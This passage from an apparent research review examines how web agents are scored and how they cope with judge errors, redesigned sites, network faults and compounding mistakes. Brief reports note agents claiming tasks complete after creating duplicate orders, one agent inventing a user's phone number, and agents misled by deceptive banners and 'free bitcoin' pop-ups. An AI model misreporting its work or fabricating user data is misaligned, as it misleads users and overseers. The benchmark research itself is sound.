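m = (1 − β)p + α(1 − p).

Jang and colleagues compared the Online-Mind2Web judge's verdicts with human ones on 120 long runs by Opus 4.6. The judge marked about 30% of the successful runs as failures, and the other figures they report imply that it passed about 17% of the failed runs. With those error rates, the measured success rate *m* is roughly 0.17 + 0.52*p*, where *p* is the true rate. A perfect agent would score only about 70%, and a true ten-point gap between two agents would appear as about five points.

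The scores on Odysseys show some of this shrinkage. Opus 4.6 led Qwen-3.5-9B by 31 points when a model checked the requirements one by one, but by 19 points with the Online-Mind2Web judge, which gives one verdict for the whole run. Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 also swapped ranks. The formula is a rough guide because error rates differ between agents. The weakest model in the study got 2% from the same judge, below the 17% that the formula would give an agent that never succeeds.

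Checking each requirement separately produced judgments that matched human judgments much more closely (a kappa of 0.85, compared with 0.51). The comparison somewhat favours this method because the human reviewers worked through the same list of requirements. If the list left out something the user cared about, both the method and the reviewers would miss it.

### Changing tasks and changing rules

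Scores on different sets of tasks are not comparable, even if the judging is perfect. Live tasks expire, as the earlier checks of Mind2Web showed, and developers repair or remove them differently. Akkil and colleagues had two people review all 643 WebVoyager tasks and found that more than 75 contained fixed dates, many of which had passed. Some developers moved the dates forward, which can change the difficulty, because reaching a date eight months away may take eight clicks through a calendar. Browser Use dropped 55 tasks as impossible, though many were possible but hard. Skyvern changed a request for a five-star cookie recipe to a request for one with at least 4.5 stars.

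The evaluations also differed in how results were checked. Browser Use had people review the runs that its automatic judge had failed or could not decide, but not the runs it had passed, so their corrections could only raise the score. Three of the eleven evaluations in the comparison counted a CAPTCHA as a failure, and the other eight did not explain how they handled CAPTCHAs. Few developers reported which country their agent connected from, although that can change the pages it receives.

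A revised benchmark has 535 tasks, each of which names the site the agent must use. A script fills in fresh dates. A person may step in to solve a CAPTCHA, and an agent may retry after an outage but not after its own mistake. Two reviewers judged each run by written criteria and agreed 95.9% of the time. Operator completed 68.6% of these tasks, compared with the 87% that OpenAI had reported on WebVoyager.

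OpenAI's score and the new one come from different sets of tasks, so the 18-point gap between them does not measure how much OpenAI's figure was inflated. The new set leaves out easy tasks, such as looking up the 100-metre world record, and adds harder ones, while OpenAI had removed some tasks from its own test. Several of the researchers also work for Emergence AI, which develops a competing agent. Still, the result shows that reasonable choices about tasks and rules can change a score by more than the differences developers advertise.

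Benchmark errors can also make agents look worse than they are. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (Dong, Ma and colleagues, 2026) re-examined 150 runs that five benchmarks had recorded as failures. Two AI models reviewed every run, and two groups of people reviewed 104 of them, including all those on which the models disagreed. The review concluded that 15.3% of the runs had been wrongly recorded as failures. In 10.7% of the runs, the agent had done the task but the checking program had rejected it, and in another 4.7% the task was impossible.

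The problems varied by benchmark. On WebArena, which uses replica sites, the checker rejected correct answers in 5 of 23 runs, including one where the agent had correctly listed the requested book recommendations. On AssistantBench, which uses the open web, 5 of 23 tasks were broken, for example because a search engine returned an error and the alternative required a CAPTCHA. None of the 24 runs from WorkArena, where a program checks records in a business database, had a wrong verdict. With so few runs per benchmark, these rates are rough. The reviewers also disagreed, with the four sets of reviews putting the share of wrong verdicts on the 104 shared runs anywhere from 7.7% to 20.2%.

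Dong and colleagues looked only at recorded failures, so their figure doesn't measure undeserved passes. On ClawBench, for example, Sonnet 4.6 passed a donation-form task despite inventing the user's phone number. Undeserved passes matter more as agents improve, because most runs now pass. If one pass in ten were wrong, a reported success rate of 93% would really be about 84%.

Judging errors alone cannot explain the large gains reported on Online-Mind2Web. Two of the entries near 90% have public results, and the best agents in the office test, where a program checks the files, made almost no mistakes. But a difference of a few points between two companies' scores means little unless the same judge scored both on the same tasks.

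### Why a live score does not isolate unfamiliar pages

Suppose an agent succeeds nine times out of ten when ordering a desk lamp from a large shop, but only half the time when booking a boiler inspection on a local firm's website. The firm's pages may be less familiar to the agent. The booking may also take more steps, use a more awkward calendar, or require an account. We can't tell which of these explains the gap from the success rates alone.

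Task length alone can produce a large gap in success rates. If an agent had a 98% chance of getting each step right and could never correct a mistake, it would complete 82% of 10-step tasks and 36% of 50-step tasks, even if the pages were equally familiar. According to Steel.dev, Claude 3.7's success rate on Online-Mind2Web fell from 90.4% on easy tasks to 32.4% on hard ones. Difficulty on that benchmark is based only on the number of steps a person took.

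Odysseys (Jang et al.) bases task difficulty on both the number of steps and the number of different sites. A hard task therefore gives an agent more chances to meet an unfamiliar page, but also more chances to lose track, run out of steps or forget a requirement. Comparing scores on easy and hard tasks cannot separate these causes of failure.

Researchers also can't use how well known a site is to judge whether it is unfamiliar to an agent. Akkil and colleagues found that Operator completed every task on Apple's website in the revised WebVoyager but only 35% of those on Booking.com. Booking.com is one of the most visited travel sites in the world, so it is unlikely to have been much less familiar to Operator than Apple's site. Its tasks involve dates, room types and filters, which are hard to handle on any site. An agent might also have practised on a small site.

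Reading the failed runs can rule out unfamiliarity as the cause in some cases, as when a site blocks the agent or the agent stops before submitting a completed form. In others the cause remains unclear. Dong and colleagues found that in 29.5% of the genuine failures, the agent's decisive error was to repeat an action that had no effect. One agent clicked "ALL RESULTS" 27 times while the page continued to show "No Results". It may never have seen a page that worked that way, or it may do the same thing on pages it knows well.

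To tell these apart, researchers have to hold the task fixed and change only the page, as Ishmam and Marino did with their rebuilt websites.

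## How much worse do agents do when a website is new or redesigned?

*Mind2Web* (Deng, Gu and colleagues, 2023) reported the first large measurement of how well web agents perform on unfamiliar sites. The best model chose the right next action 52% of the time on websites from its training set and 39% of the time on websites it had never seen.

### New tasks, new websites and new domains

Deng and colleagues trained their models on 1,009 recorded tasks from 73 websites and kept three other groups of tasks for testing. The scores below are for their best model, Google's Flan-T5 XL:

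| Test group | What the model had not seen | Tasks | Steps right | Whole tasks right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks | The task, though it knew the site | 252 | 52.0% | 5.2% |
| New websites | The site, though it knew others of the same kind | 177 | 38.9% | 5.1% |
| New domains | Any site offering information or services | 912 | 39.6% | 2.9% |

A smaller model first picked the 50 most promising elements on each page. Flan-T5 then chose among them by answering a series of multiple-choice questions. A step counted as correct only if the model chose both the right element and the right operation, and a task counted as correct only if every step was correct.

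The whole-task scores are too low to show much, with only 13 tasks completed in the first group, 9 in the second and 26 in the third. The step scores are better evidence, and they barely differ between new websites and new domains. Deng and colleagues infer that the main difficulty is the variety of page designs and interactions, rather than the subject of the site.

The tasks on new websites might also be harder. GPT-3.5's scores help test this, because it had no training on any of the sites and saw only three worked examples. It got 17.4% of steps right on the new tasks, 16.2% on the new websites and 18.6% in the new domains, so the groups seem about equally hard. GPT-4's scores fell from 36.2% on the new tasks to 30.1% on the new websites and 26.4% in the new domains, but it attempted only 50 tasks from each group.

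According to *AdaptAgent* (2024), the 52% score may be inflated because many of the "new" tasks closely resemble training tasks from the same site. Some of the 13-point gap may therefore come from near-repeats of tasks rather than familiarity with the site.

*WebLINX* (2024) reports a similar result from a second set of recordings. Lù, Kasner and Reddy collected 2,337 demonstrations on 155 real websites, in which one person gave instructions by chat and another carried them out in a browser. They scored models on how closely each action matched the person's. Meta's Llama-2 13B, trained on these demonstrations, scored 37.0 on familiar sites, 27.0 on new sites of a familiar kind, and 24.3 on new kinds of site. Lù and colleagues explain that a model that has learned to book a table at one restaurant can adapt to another restaurant, but will struggle to book a medical appointment.

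Without that training, Llama-2 scored 5.6 on the familiar sites and 5.2 across all the unfamiliar conditions combined. The trained model scored 25.2 in the unfamiliar conditions, so training added 20 points there, roughly two-thirds of the about 31 points it added on familiar sites.

Both tests used recorded pages, so the models never had to deal with the results of their own mistakes. They also got no credit for a valid route that the person recorded hadn't taken. Deng and colleagues had also tidied their recordings, for instance by removing the clicks that closed pop-up windows at the start of a task. In both tests, the unfamiliar sites came with different tasks, which makes it hard to isolate the effect of the pages.

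### The same tasks on six designs

Ishmam and Marino avoided this last problem by setting the same tasks on each version of their rebuilt websites. Their benchmark, TimeWarp, has an encyclopedia, a news site and a shop, each in six designs. Designs 1 to 5 imitate eras of the web from about 2000 to 2025, and Design 6 is a plain interface that belongs to no era. All six designs of a site use the same stored content.

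The researchers wrote 231 goals by hand, which makes 1,386 tasks across the six designs. One goal is to count the sound bars that cost less than $150. Another is to order a small black player for mini vinyl records and report the confirmation code. A program checks the answers to all but two of the goals.

The designs change what the agent must do as well as what it sees. On design 5 of the news site, for example, it has to click an icon before it can type a search. Design 5 of the shop shows pop-up adverts. The encyclopedia changes much less. Its longest design has an accessibility tree about 1.1 times as long as its shortest, compared with four times for the shop.

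People completed 97.1% of the test tasks on every design, which shows that they can do nearly all of these tasks. The scores are identical partly because of the procedure. Participants tried each task on one randomly chosen design, then retried a selection on all six, including every task they had got wrong and some of the harder ones they had got right. Nobody tried the easier tasks on more than one design.

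Agents did far worse, and how much the design mattered depended on the form of the observation. Qwen-3 VL 8B, a small open model that accepts text and images, had these success rates without any training on TimeWarp:

| Observation | Worst design | Best design | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page code | 20.4% | 27.8% | 7.4 points |
| Accessibility tree | 19.4% | 27.5% | 8.1 points |
| Screenshot with numbered marks | 2.6% | 21.4% | 18.8 points |

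Chance could account for at least part of the differences for text. Each score comes from three attempts at 103 test goals, so even if the design made no difference, the best and worst of six such scores could be about six points apart. The 18.8-point difference for marked screenshots is far too large to be due to chance.

With marked screenshots, the model did worst on the three oldest designs, where it completed between 2.6% and 7.8% of the tasks. Those designs are least like the pages in recent training data, but they are also awkward to navigate visually, so either could have caused the failures. With unmarked screenshots, the model completed almost no tasks on any design, so the one-point spread across designs isn't evidence of robustness.

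Some newer models are much better at working from screenshots. *ComponentBench* (2026) tests agents on individual parts of an interface, such as menus and date pickers. GPT-5 mini completed 83.1% of its tasks with the accessibility tree and only 48.9% with plain screenshots, but Gemini 3 Flash completed 85.4% with plain screenshots. A redesign that mainly changes a site's appearance may therefore reduce one current model's performance much more than another's.

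### What happens after training on one design

Ishmam and Marino then trained Qwen-3 4B, a text-only model, to copy successful runs on particular designs. These are its success rates with the accessibility tree:

| Training | Design 1 | Design 2 | Design 3 | Design 4 | Design 5 | Design 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None on TimeWarp | 22.0% | 18.4% | 19.4% | 20.7% | 18.8% | 23.0% |
| Design 1 only | 23.0% | 19.1% | 16.5% | 15.2% | 9.7% | 12.9% |
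| Design 5 only | 13.6% | 18.8% | 15.5% | 16.8% | 20.1% | 17.8% |
| Designs 1 to 5 | 31.7% | 30.4% | 31.7% | 31.3% | 31.0% | 29.7% |

Training on design 1 raised the model's score on that design by one point but lowered its score on design 5 by nine. Its scores fell steadily from one era to the next. Training on design 5 raised the score on that design by about one point and lowered the score on design 1 by eight. Narrow training therefore reduced the ability the model already had on unfamiliar pages.

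This didn't happen to every model. Llama-3.1 8B completed at most 1% of the tasks on any design before training, so it had little ability to lose. After training on design 1, it completed 18.1% of the tasks on that design and 7.1% on design 5. Qwen-3 4B Thinking, a version that reasons at length before acting, got worse on every design, including the one it was trained on, where its score fell from 29.1% to 14.6%. Ishmam and Marino suggest that its own reasoning clashed with the reasoning it was trained to copy.

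The gain that Lù and colleagues measured on unfamiliar sites fits this pattern, since Llama-2 could do very little before fine-tuning either. Narrow training seems most likely to harm a model that is already fairly competent, such as a strong general model that a developer fine-tunes on recordings of a single company's website.

Training on all five designs raised Qwen-3 4B's score everywhere, but it also gave the model about 630 recorded runs to learn from, compared with about 126 for a single design. The table alone can't show how much of the improvement came from the variety of designs and how much from more data.

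### One plan, many recordings

A redesign can make recorded clicks useless, but an instruction such as "choose delivery by Friday" still works. TimeTraj, the method Ishmam and Marino use to collect training examples, relies on this difference:

1. GPT-5, Gemini 3 Pro and Grok 4.1 draft a plan for each goal. They receive the desired answer along with the goal.
2. A person corrects the plan while using one design of the site, and adds checkpoints for the agent to reach along the way. The final plan must not depend on that design.
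3. GPT-5, acting as the teacher, follows the plan on each of the six designs.
4. An automatic judge checks the results, and only the successful runs become training examples.

GPT-5 succeeded on 757 of the 768 training tasks with human corrections, but on only 60–70% in a small trial without them. On 20 goals, people took an average of 27 seconds to correct a plan, compared with almost two minutes to record a run themselves.

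The smaller model then learns from these runs through a variant of behaviour cloning called TimeWarp-BC. At each step, the teacher writes out its reasoning *c*, its plan *p* and a note to remember *m*, and then takes an action *a*. Ordinary behaviour cloning trains the model to reproduce only the action, by minimising the average of

−log π(aₜ | x, Hₜ)

over the teacher's steps. TimeWarp-BC minimises the average of

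−log π(cₜ, pₜ, mₜ, aₜ | x, Hₜ),

so the model learns to produce the reasoning, plan and note as well.

Whether a model copied full responses or only actions mattered more than the number of designs it trained on. Qwen-3 4B scored 20.4% overall without training, 18.5% after copying only the actions from all six designs, and 37.7% after copying the full responses from the same designs. Llama-3.1 8B rose from 0.7% to 27.0%, but Qwen-3 4B Thinking slipped from 28.8% to 27.4%.

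Ishmam and Marino also tested the parts separately, using Qwen-3 4B on design 6. When trained only to copy actions, it scored 23.3%, about the same as with no training. Adding only the notes raised this to 25.2%, only the reasoning to 25.9%, and only the plan to 29.5%. With all three, it scored 38.5%. A likely reason is that an action such as "click element 23" makes sense only on one page, while the plan behind it applies to any design.

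The best test of an unfamiliar design left design 6 out of the training. Qwen-3 4B, trained with the full responses on the other five designs, completed 29.7% of the tasks on design 6, compared with 23.0% for the untrained model. This was almost as good as its 30.4% to 31.7% on the five designs it was trained on. But the sites and their content were the same as in training, so the test covered redesigned sites, not new ones.

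Another measure in the paper, the flip rate, is harder to interpret. It is the share of goals that an agent completes on at least one design but not on all. Training lowered it from 75.3% to 63.8%. Ishmam and Marino interpret a flip as a failure caused by the design, but an agent that succeeds on a page can also fail on a second attempt at the same page. An agent with a 20% chance of success on every goal and design would have a flip rate of about 74%, even though the design had no effect on its success.

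Models trained on design 6 and then on design 1 got worse at design 6. Agents trained with TimeWarp-BC did better than agents trained with ordinary behavior cloning on WebArena-Lite, a separate benchmark with other sites. But agents did worse on TimeWarp when they were trained on WebArena-Lite first.

### Why more designs should help

Ishmam and Marino prove two bounds that help to explain these results. Suppose a site's designs are random draws from some larger set of possible designs. The model trains on *k* of them, with *M* examples from each. Let *B* be the largest possible loss on an example, where a higher loss means a worse imitation of the teacher, and let |Θ| be the number of policies the model could represent. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

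expected loss on a new design ≤ training loss + B√(L / 2kM) + B√(L / 2k),

where L = log(4|Θ| / δ).

The middle term shrinks as the total number of examples grows. The last term contains only *k*, so it shrinks only when the model trains on more designs. If a developer records a thousand more orders on the same version of a shop, the middle term shrinks but the last one doesn't.

The other bound concerns one particular unseen design *u*:

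loss on u ≤ the smallest value of [loss on v + disc(u, v)] among the training designs v.

Here disc(u, v) is the largest possible difference in loss between the two designs for any available policy. An agent is therefore safest when at least one design in its training resembles the new one. This matches the steady fall in Qwen-3 4B's scores after it trained on design 1 alone.

The form of the bounds is useful, but their numerical values are too large to be informative. For Qwen-3 4B, which has about four billion parameters, at 16 bits per parameter and with five training designs, the last term of the first bound is more than 60,000 times *B*, even though the loss can never exceed *B*. Ishmam and Marino acknowledge that the constants are very large and that the bounds apply to imitation loss, not the success rate.

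Both bounds also measure loss only on the histories that the teacher produced, so they do not cover policy-induced shift.

### How well do old designs stand in for future ones?

TimeWarp tested agents running on models with 4 to 12 billion parameters. Its three sites don't cover social media, online document editors, or health and government services. The researchers reconstructed the designs with the help of coding agents and archived pages, but measurements of the pages, such as how they are laid out, follow the web's real history.

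The larger uncertainty is whether performance on old designs predicts performance on future ones. A model has probably read a good deal of old page code and text about old websites in pretraining, but it can't have read about a design that doesn't exist yet. Most real redesigns, though, are smaller than a jump from 2000 to 2025. *SKILL.nb* (2026) gives an example from GitLab, a platform for software projects. In version 15.7, a user opened a project's history by clicking the number of commits (saved changes). Version 16.11 had a separate History button, and by version 18.9 the button had moved. An agent that had learned to click the number would need to find the button, but the button is clearly labeled.

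For agents that read text, how developers build a page can matter more than how it looks. In *Affora*, Gao (2026) tested agents on 60 interface components in plain HTML and in eight popular component libraries, which are sets of ready-made menus, sliders and similar parts. A mid-tier model completed 91% of the tasks with plain HTML, but between 68% and 87% with the libraries. Gao also applied 16 visual themes to five components without changing their underlying structure. Agents that read the page's structure completed 99.5% of the tasks with both the original look and the new themes, while agents that worked from images dropped from 94% to 92%. A shop could therefore change all its colours and fonts without affecting a text-based agent, but cause failures by switching to a library whose menus hide their options until opened.

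A redesign can also make a site easier for agents. *Augmenting Interface Usability Heuristics for Reliable Computer-Use Agents* (2026) revised interfaces according to four design principles, and each principle on its own raised agents' success on selected tasks, by as much as 35 points for Qwen3-VL. Ordinary software updates can have the same effect. In *A Decade in a Day* (2026), Wu, Tao and Guo gave Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek V4 Flash identical tasks on four releases of each of six desktop programs. Both models did better on the newest release than on the oldest in every program. In the mapping program QGIS, Haiku's success rate rose from 33% to 65%, partly because newer releases had single commands for jobs that used to take many. The agents used each program's commands for developers rather than its windows and buttons, so the result may not carry over to web pages.

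### Do stronger models have the same problem?

No published test has run the strongest models of late 2026 on the same web tasks across several designs. The nearest result on TimeWarp is the small trial in which GPT-5 succeeded on 60–70% of tasks across the designs, far above the small models' scores. Humans had not corrected the plans GPT-5 followed, but the models that wrote them had the answers, so GPT-5 had more help than an ordinary agent would.

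In the closest comparable experiment with commercial models, Ullrich, Su and colleagues (*OpenApps*, 2025) built six simple apps, including a calendar, a messenger and a shop, and varied their appearance and content. Some versions had a dark theme or a hard-to-read font, and others had German text or long descriptions. Seven agents attempted 15 short tasks, such as adding "buy milk" to a to-do list, in more than 10,000 runs altogether.

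Claude 4 Sonnet's success rate at sending a message ranged from 75% on the best version to 20% on the worst, and GPT-4o's ranged from 42% to 0%. The average success rate of Kimi-VL, a small open model, ranged from 63% to 4% across all its tasks. The same change could raise one agent's score and lower another's, as the German versions did.

The figures for Claude and GPT-4o overstate the effect of a typical redesign. They come from a single task and compare the best of several versions with the worst, which exaggerates random variation. Some versions also contained text meant to mislead the agent, such as a banner saying that the task was complete. Even so, a 55-point range on the simple task of sending a message suggests that commercial models in 2025 were still sensitive to changes that would hardly slow a person down.

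*WebPageBench* (Emelyanov, Tikhonova and colleagues, 2026), a newer benchmark, could provide a much cleaner answer. It uses six imitation Russian websites on which the researchers can replace one control and leave the rest of the task unchanged. In a train booking, for instance, the agent either picks the date from a pop-up calendar or types it into a field, and the same program checks the result. The benchmark has 65 original tasks and 87 variants, 82 of which change exactly one control. Emelyanov and colleagues define an agent's sensitivity to a control as its success rate on the original tasks minus its success rate on their variants. Their leaderboard covers 24 combinations of model and agent software, each tested on all 152 tasks, but it doesn't score the originals and variants separately.

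## What happens when a page loads late, fails or is covered by a pop-up?

An agent can know a site well, choose the right action, and still fail because the action has no effect or an unexpected one. For example, a shop's server may return an error when the agent clicks "Order", or a pop-up may cover the button just before the click. A redesign mostly changes what the agent observes (oₜ), while a fault changes what its action leads to (P(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ, aₜ)), so practice on more page designs may do little to help with faults. The agent has to check whether its last action worked, then decide whether to wait, reload the page, repeat the action or try another route.

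### When a click on "Order" times out

Suppose the agent has filled in the address and clicked "Order". The page hangs, then shows a timeout message. Any of three things may have happened:

- The shop never received the order.
- The shop accepted the order, but the confirmation got lost on the way back.
- The request is still on its way, and the shop will accept it in a minute or two.

The agent sees the same message in all three cases. If it clicks again, the user gets one lamp in the first case and two in the others. If it stops, the user may get no lamp.

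An agent can avoid placing a duplicate order by checking the order history before clicking again, provided the shop has already accepted the first order. If the first request is still on its way, the order won't appear in the history, so the agent orders again and both orders go through.

Li (2026), in *Where Does Exactly-Once Live?*, proves that an agent cannot rule out duplicate orders just by checking the order history. Suppose an agent always completes the task within time *T* when its first request never arrives. It must then send a second request within that time. Let λ be the delay before an accepted order appears in the history. If the first request takes longer than *T* + λ to go through, the agent sees the same thing as if the request had been lost, so it orders twice. Waiting longer is safe only if the agent knows the maximum time a request can take, and few services publish one.

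A shop can prevent duplicates with an idempotency key, a code sent with a request and every repeat of it. The shop acts on each key at most once. *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) builds the key from the agent's identity, the action's type and content, and the approximate time.

Li tested nine recent models on simulated services such as billing and email, using tool calls rather than a browser. When only the confirmation was lost, frontier models that had been told to do everything exactly once created duplicates in 0.5% of runs, and weaker models did so in 18%. When the request was still on its way, the frontier models created duplicates in 56% of runs. Across the models and faults, the duplicate rate fell from 28% to 4% when every service accepted idempotency keys, which identify repeated requests. In 90% of the runs with a duplicate, the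 agent reported that the task was complete. In a browser, the website's own code usually has to attach the key, so an agent can't easily prevent duplicates on a shopping site that doesn't use them.

A lucky retry can also hide a bad decision. *RetryBench* (2026) therefore counts an unjustified retry as a mistake even when no duplicate follows.

### Adding faults to existing tests

Kara and colleagues built WAREX to add faults to existing benchmarks without changing the agents or the websites. WAREX is a proxy, a program that handles all traffic between the browser and the site. It decrypts each response, then passes it on unchanged, delays it or replaces it. The researchers choose the fault and when it occurs, for example on the first visit to a certain address or at random points in a task.

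They tested three faults in 2025:

- **Network error:** the page stalls for 10 seconds, then an error page appears.
- **Server error:** the agent receives an error page with the status code 500.
- **JavaScript fault:** the page's scripts arrive 10 seconds late, so some buttons or images are missing or don't work.

When a page fails to load, a person would usually reload it. Researchers tested whether agents would do the same on three benchmarks, using a different agent based on OpenAI's GPT-4o for each. An agent called SteP attempted 660 tasks on WebArena's replica sites. REAL's demonstration agent was tested on that benchmark, which has 112 tasks on imitations of sites such as Amazon and Uber. WebVoyager's own agent attempted all of that benchmark's tasks on live websites. In some runs, the researchers also instructed the agent to expect temporary errors and refresh the page.

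| Condition | WebArena | REAL | WebVoyager |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault | 12.4% | 17.0% | 42.0% |
| Network error | 3.7% | 4.5% | 2.0% |
| Network error, told to refresh | 7.1% | 3.6% | 41.0% |
| Server error | 5.3% | 7.1% | 30.0% |
| Server error, told to refresh | 9.0% | 8.9% | 41.0% |

SteP often stopped early, averaging only about 3 steps per task with either server or network errors, compared with 12.6 without faults. WebVoyager's agent had a built-in rule to go to Google after an error. This let it continue many tasks after a server error but didn't help with network errors.

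The instruction to refresh helped on WebArena but made almost no difference on REAL, where 4.5% and 3.6% correspond to five and four tasks. It seems to have nearly restored the score on WebVoyager, but this is uncertain because the gain under server errors is 0.25% in the paper's text and 11 points in its table. Models also differed in how they followed the instruction. On REAL, Qwen2.5-VL reloaded pages 90 times in the server-error runs and twice in the network-error runs, while gpt-oss-20b reloaded them 107 and 42 times, respectively.

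Late scripts had little effect on WebVoyager. WebArena and REAL use fewer scripts, so each delay had a larger effect. The software that controls the browser also mattered. Agents that used Playwright got noticeably worse when delays exceeded 5 seconds, but WebVoyager's agent, which used Selenium, got worse only beyond 30 seconds.

Agents usually coped with pop-ups that had a close button. But when a pop-up offered free bitcoin and had a large button to accept, three models clicked that button on between 87% and 98% of the REAL tasks.

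The 2025 paper doesn't report how often the network and server errors occurred during each task, so we can't tell how much damage a single error did or how much came from repeated ones.

### Training on failures

For the 2026 version of their paper, Kara and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, a small open model, on trajectories in which an agent met a WAREX fault and recovered. This raised the model's error recovery rate by 88.9% in relative terms, but the abstract doesn't give the rates before and after. The rate could have risen from 9% to 17% or from 45% to 85%, so the trained model may still fail to recover most of the time.

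A model could also improve on such a test just by learning to refresh whenever it sees an error, but refreshing doesn't always work. *RealGUINoise* (2026) includes an error page whose "retry" button always leads back to the same error.

### Six disturbances on ten websites

In *StressWeb*, Bai, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a wider range of problems. They used AI to generate ten websites, including a shop, an email service and a restaurant booking site, and checked them by hand. Eight models attempted 149 tasks on the undisturbed sites and under each of six disturbances. A program checked milestones within each task, such as reaching the right page or filling in a form correctly. The scores below are the average share of milestones passed, so they are not comparable with WAREX's success rates.

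| Condition | What the agent faces | Average score | Average steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undisturbed | The site works normally | 53.9% | 62 |
| Noise | Decoy elements and broken-up text clutter the page code | 49.8% | 64 |
| Failure | Some clicks and typing have no effect | 46.1% | 67 |
| Chaos | Elements are rotated, resized or moved | 45.8% | 64 |
| Pop-up | Pop-ups with varying text and buttons interrupt the task | 43.0% | 73 |
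| Explained double-click | Some buttons need a double click, and the page says so | 31.3% | 87 |
| Unexplained double-click | The same, but without the explanation | 26.2% | 91 |

The severity is adjustable, but all the tests used one moderate level. In the failure condition, each action had a 35% chance of having no effect. Someone who repeated every failed action until it worked would need 1 / (1 − 0.35), or about 1.54, attempts per action on average, so a task that normally takes 7 steps would take about 10.8. The graduate students who provided the human baseline took 10.3 steps and passed every milestone. An agent that never retried would complete seven actions only about 5% of the time (0.65⁷). The models kept about 86% of their undisturbed score, so they must have retried often.

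Repeating a single click doesn't help when the button needs a double click. A single click selected the item, which gave the agent a hint, but the models rarely worked out the rule. In about 96% of runs with this disturbance, the agent performed the same action at least twice in a row, and one agent did so 92 times. Explaining the rule on the page raised the average score by only five points, though Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro each gained about ten.

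The models also struggled on the undisturbed sites. They took an average of 62 steps there, compared with 7 for the students, and 58% of those runs contained immediate repeats. Some of the failures under disturbance may therefore reflect a general difficulty with the sites or the control software.

### Do the best agents stay ahead?

In StressWeb, the models that did best on undisturbed pages mostly stayed ahead on disturbed ones. OpenAI's o4-mini had the highest undisturbed score, 61.4%, and led under five of the six disturbances. Under the other, the explained double-click, Gemini 2.5 Pro led Claude Opus 4.5 by 0.4 points and o4-mini by 1.1. Gemini was second overall both with and without disturbances. Claude Opus 4.5 changed rank the most, rising from fifth to third. Bai and colleagues describe robustness as a separate ability, but their rankings suggest that more skilled models are generally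 more robust.

WAREX is a weaker test of this because its main experiment used the same model throughout and a different benchmark for each agent. WebVoyager's agent had the highest score without faults and the lowest with network errors. This suggests that an agent can score well on working pages and still be vulnerable to one type of fault.

There is better evidence from newer models. Yin, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions*, had agents attempt 519 tasks on self-hosted websites, once normally and once with a deliberate change. Some changes were faults, such as slow responses, temporary errors and clicks that the page ignored. Others were misleading content, such as decoy records. All six agents in this table used the Browser Use software:

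| Model | Success on unchanged sites | Success on changed sites |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 72.1% | 44.5% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 63.2% | 42.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 61.3% | 35.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 54.5% | 31.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 50.3% | 28.1% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 33.1% | 15.2% |

The agents rank in the same order in both columns, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's lead over Gemini 3 Flash shrank from nine points to two. A test on working pages can therefore show which agent is likely to do better under faults, but not how well it will do.

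False confirmations, where the site appeared to accept a change but didn't save it, caused many of the failures. Agents failed 70% of the 504 runs with this fault. Tasks that mainly required waiting or retrying at a sensible pace showed some of the smallest drops in performance. These models seem to have more trouble checking that an action worked than waiting for a slow page.

### Are the added faults worse than real ones?

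Some of the simulated fault rates are almost certainly higher than those on real websites, since a shop where 35% of clicks did nothing would soon lose its customers. Kara and colleagues chose their faults from studies published between 2005 and 2011, and neither they nor Bai and colleagues matched the frequency of faults to measurements from today's websites. The closest evidence from live sites comes from recorded scripts that Zhang, Yao and colleagues replayed. More than half of the scripts failed, partly because of problems such as covered buttons. This confirms that such problems occur on real sites, but we can't infer from it how often an agent's click would fail.

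Even rare faults can affect many long tasks. If each action has a probability *q* of encountering a fault, the probability of at least one fault in a task with *n* actions is 1 − (1 − *q*)ⁿ. With a 1% chance per action, about 40% of 50-action tasks would have at least one fault, compared with about 5% at a 0.1% chance.

An agent's overall success rate depends on the share of tasks that meet a fault, *f*, and on its success rates without and with one, p₀ and p₁:

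overall success = (1 − f)p₀ + f p₁.

Based on Gemini 3.1 Pro's two success rates in the table, its overall success rate would fall from 72.1% to 70.7% if 5% of tasks included a change like those in the experiment, and to 58.3% if half did. The tests therefore help estimate what happens once a fault occurs, but their scores are not forecasts of success on the live web.

Comparing agents with people helps show whether the faults are unreasonably hard. Yin and colleagues allowed only changes that matched a real kind of failure and that a user could detect and work around. On a subset of 140 tasks, people's success rate still fell by 10.0 points on their first attempt and by 5.7 points when they repeated the task straight away. The six agents' success rates fell by an average of 22.9 points on the full set, more than twice people's first-attempt drop.

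StressWeb's double-click rule seems less realistic, because few websites require double clicks. Without the two double-click conditions, pop-ups cause the largest average drop in StressWeb, at 11 points.

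## Why does one wrong action make the next more likely?

A wrong action often leaves a web agent on a page unlike any in its training examples, where it is more likely to choose badly again. Suppose the agent ordering the desk lamp clicks "Save for later" instead of "Add to basket" and then goes to the checkout. The shop shows an empty basket, which never happened in the recorded orders the agent learned from. The wrong click also stays in the history that the agent reads before each step, which can mislead a language model even on a page like those it was trained on.

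### How errors add up

The basic theory comes from imitation learning, the study of programs that learn by copying an expert. *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2010) showed that the gap between such a program's performance and the expert's can grow with the square of the task's length.

Let T be the number of steps in the task. Let ε be the probability that the policy departs from the expert's action at any one step, measured on the states the expert visits. Each bad step costs at most 1. The argument then runs as follows:

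1. Until its first mistake, the agent does what the expert would do and reaches the same kinds of state. Its chance of making that first mistake at step t is therefore at most ε.
2. The mistake may take the agent to a state that no demonstration covered. Its training guarantees nothing there, so in the worst case every step from t to the end goes wrong, at a cost of T − t + 1.
3. Adding this up over all values of t gives an extra cost of at most ε(T + (T − 1) + … + 1) = εT(T + 1)/2.

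The published bound on the extra loss is εT², which also covers policies that make most of their errors early. If a mistake had no effect on later steps, the bound would be εT.

If an agent has a 1% chance of going off course at each step (ε = 0.01) and never recovers, it spends an average of about 2 steps off course in a 20-step task and about 7 in a 40-step task. Doubling the task length almost quadruples the number of steps off course. The growth slows as εT approaches 1, because an agent can't be off course for more than the T steps in the task.

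Ross and colleagues note that in some problems the total error does grow this fast. On most websites a single wrong click does less damage, because the agent can usually go back.

### Training on the agent's own mistakes

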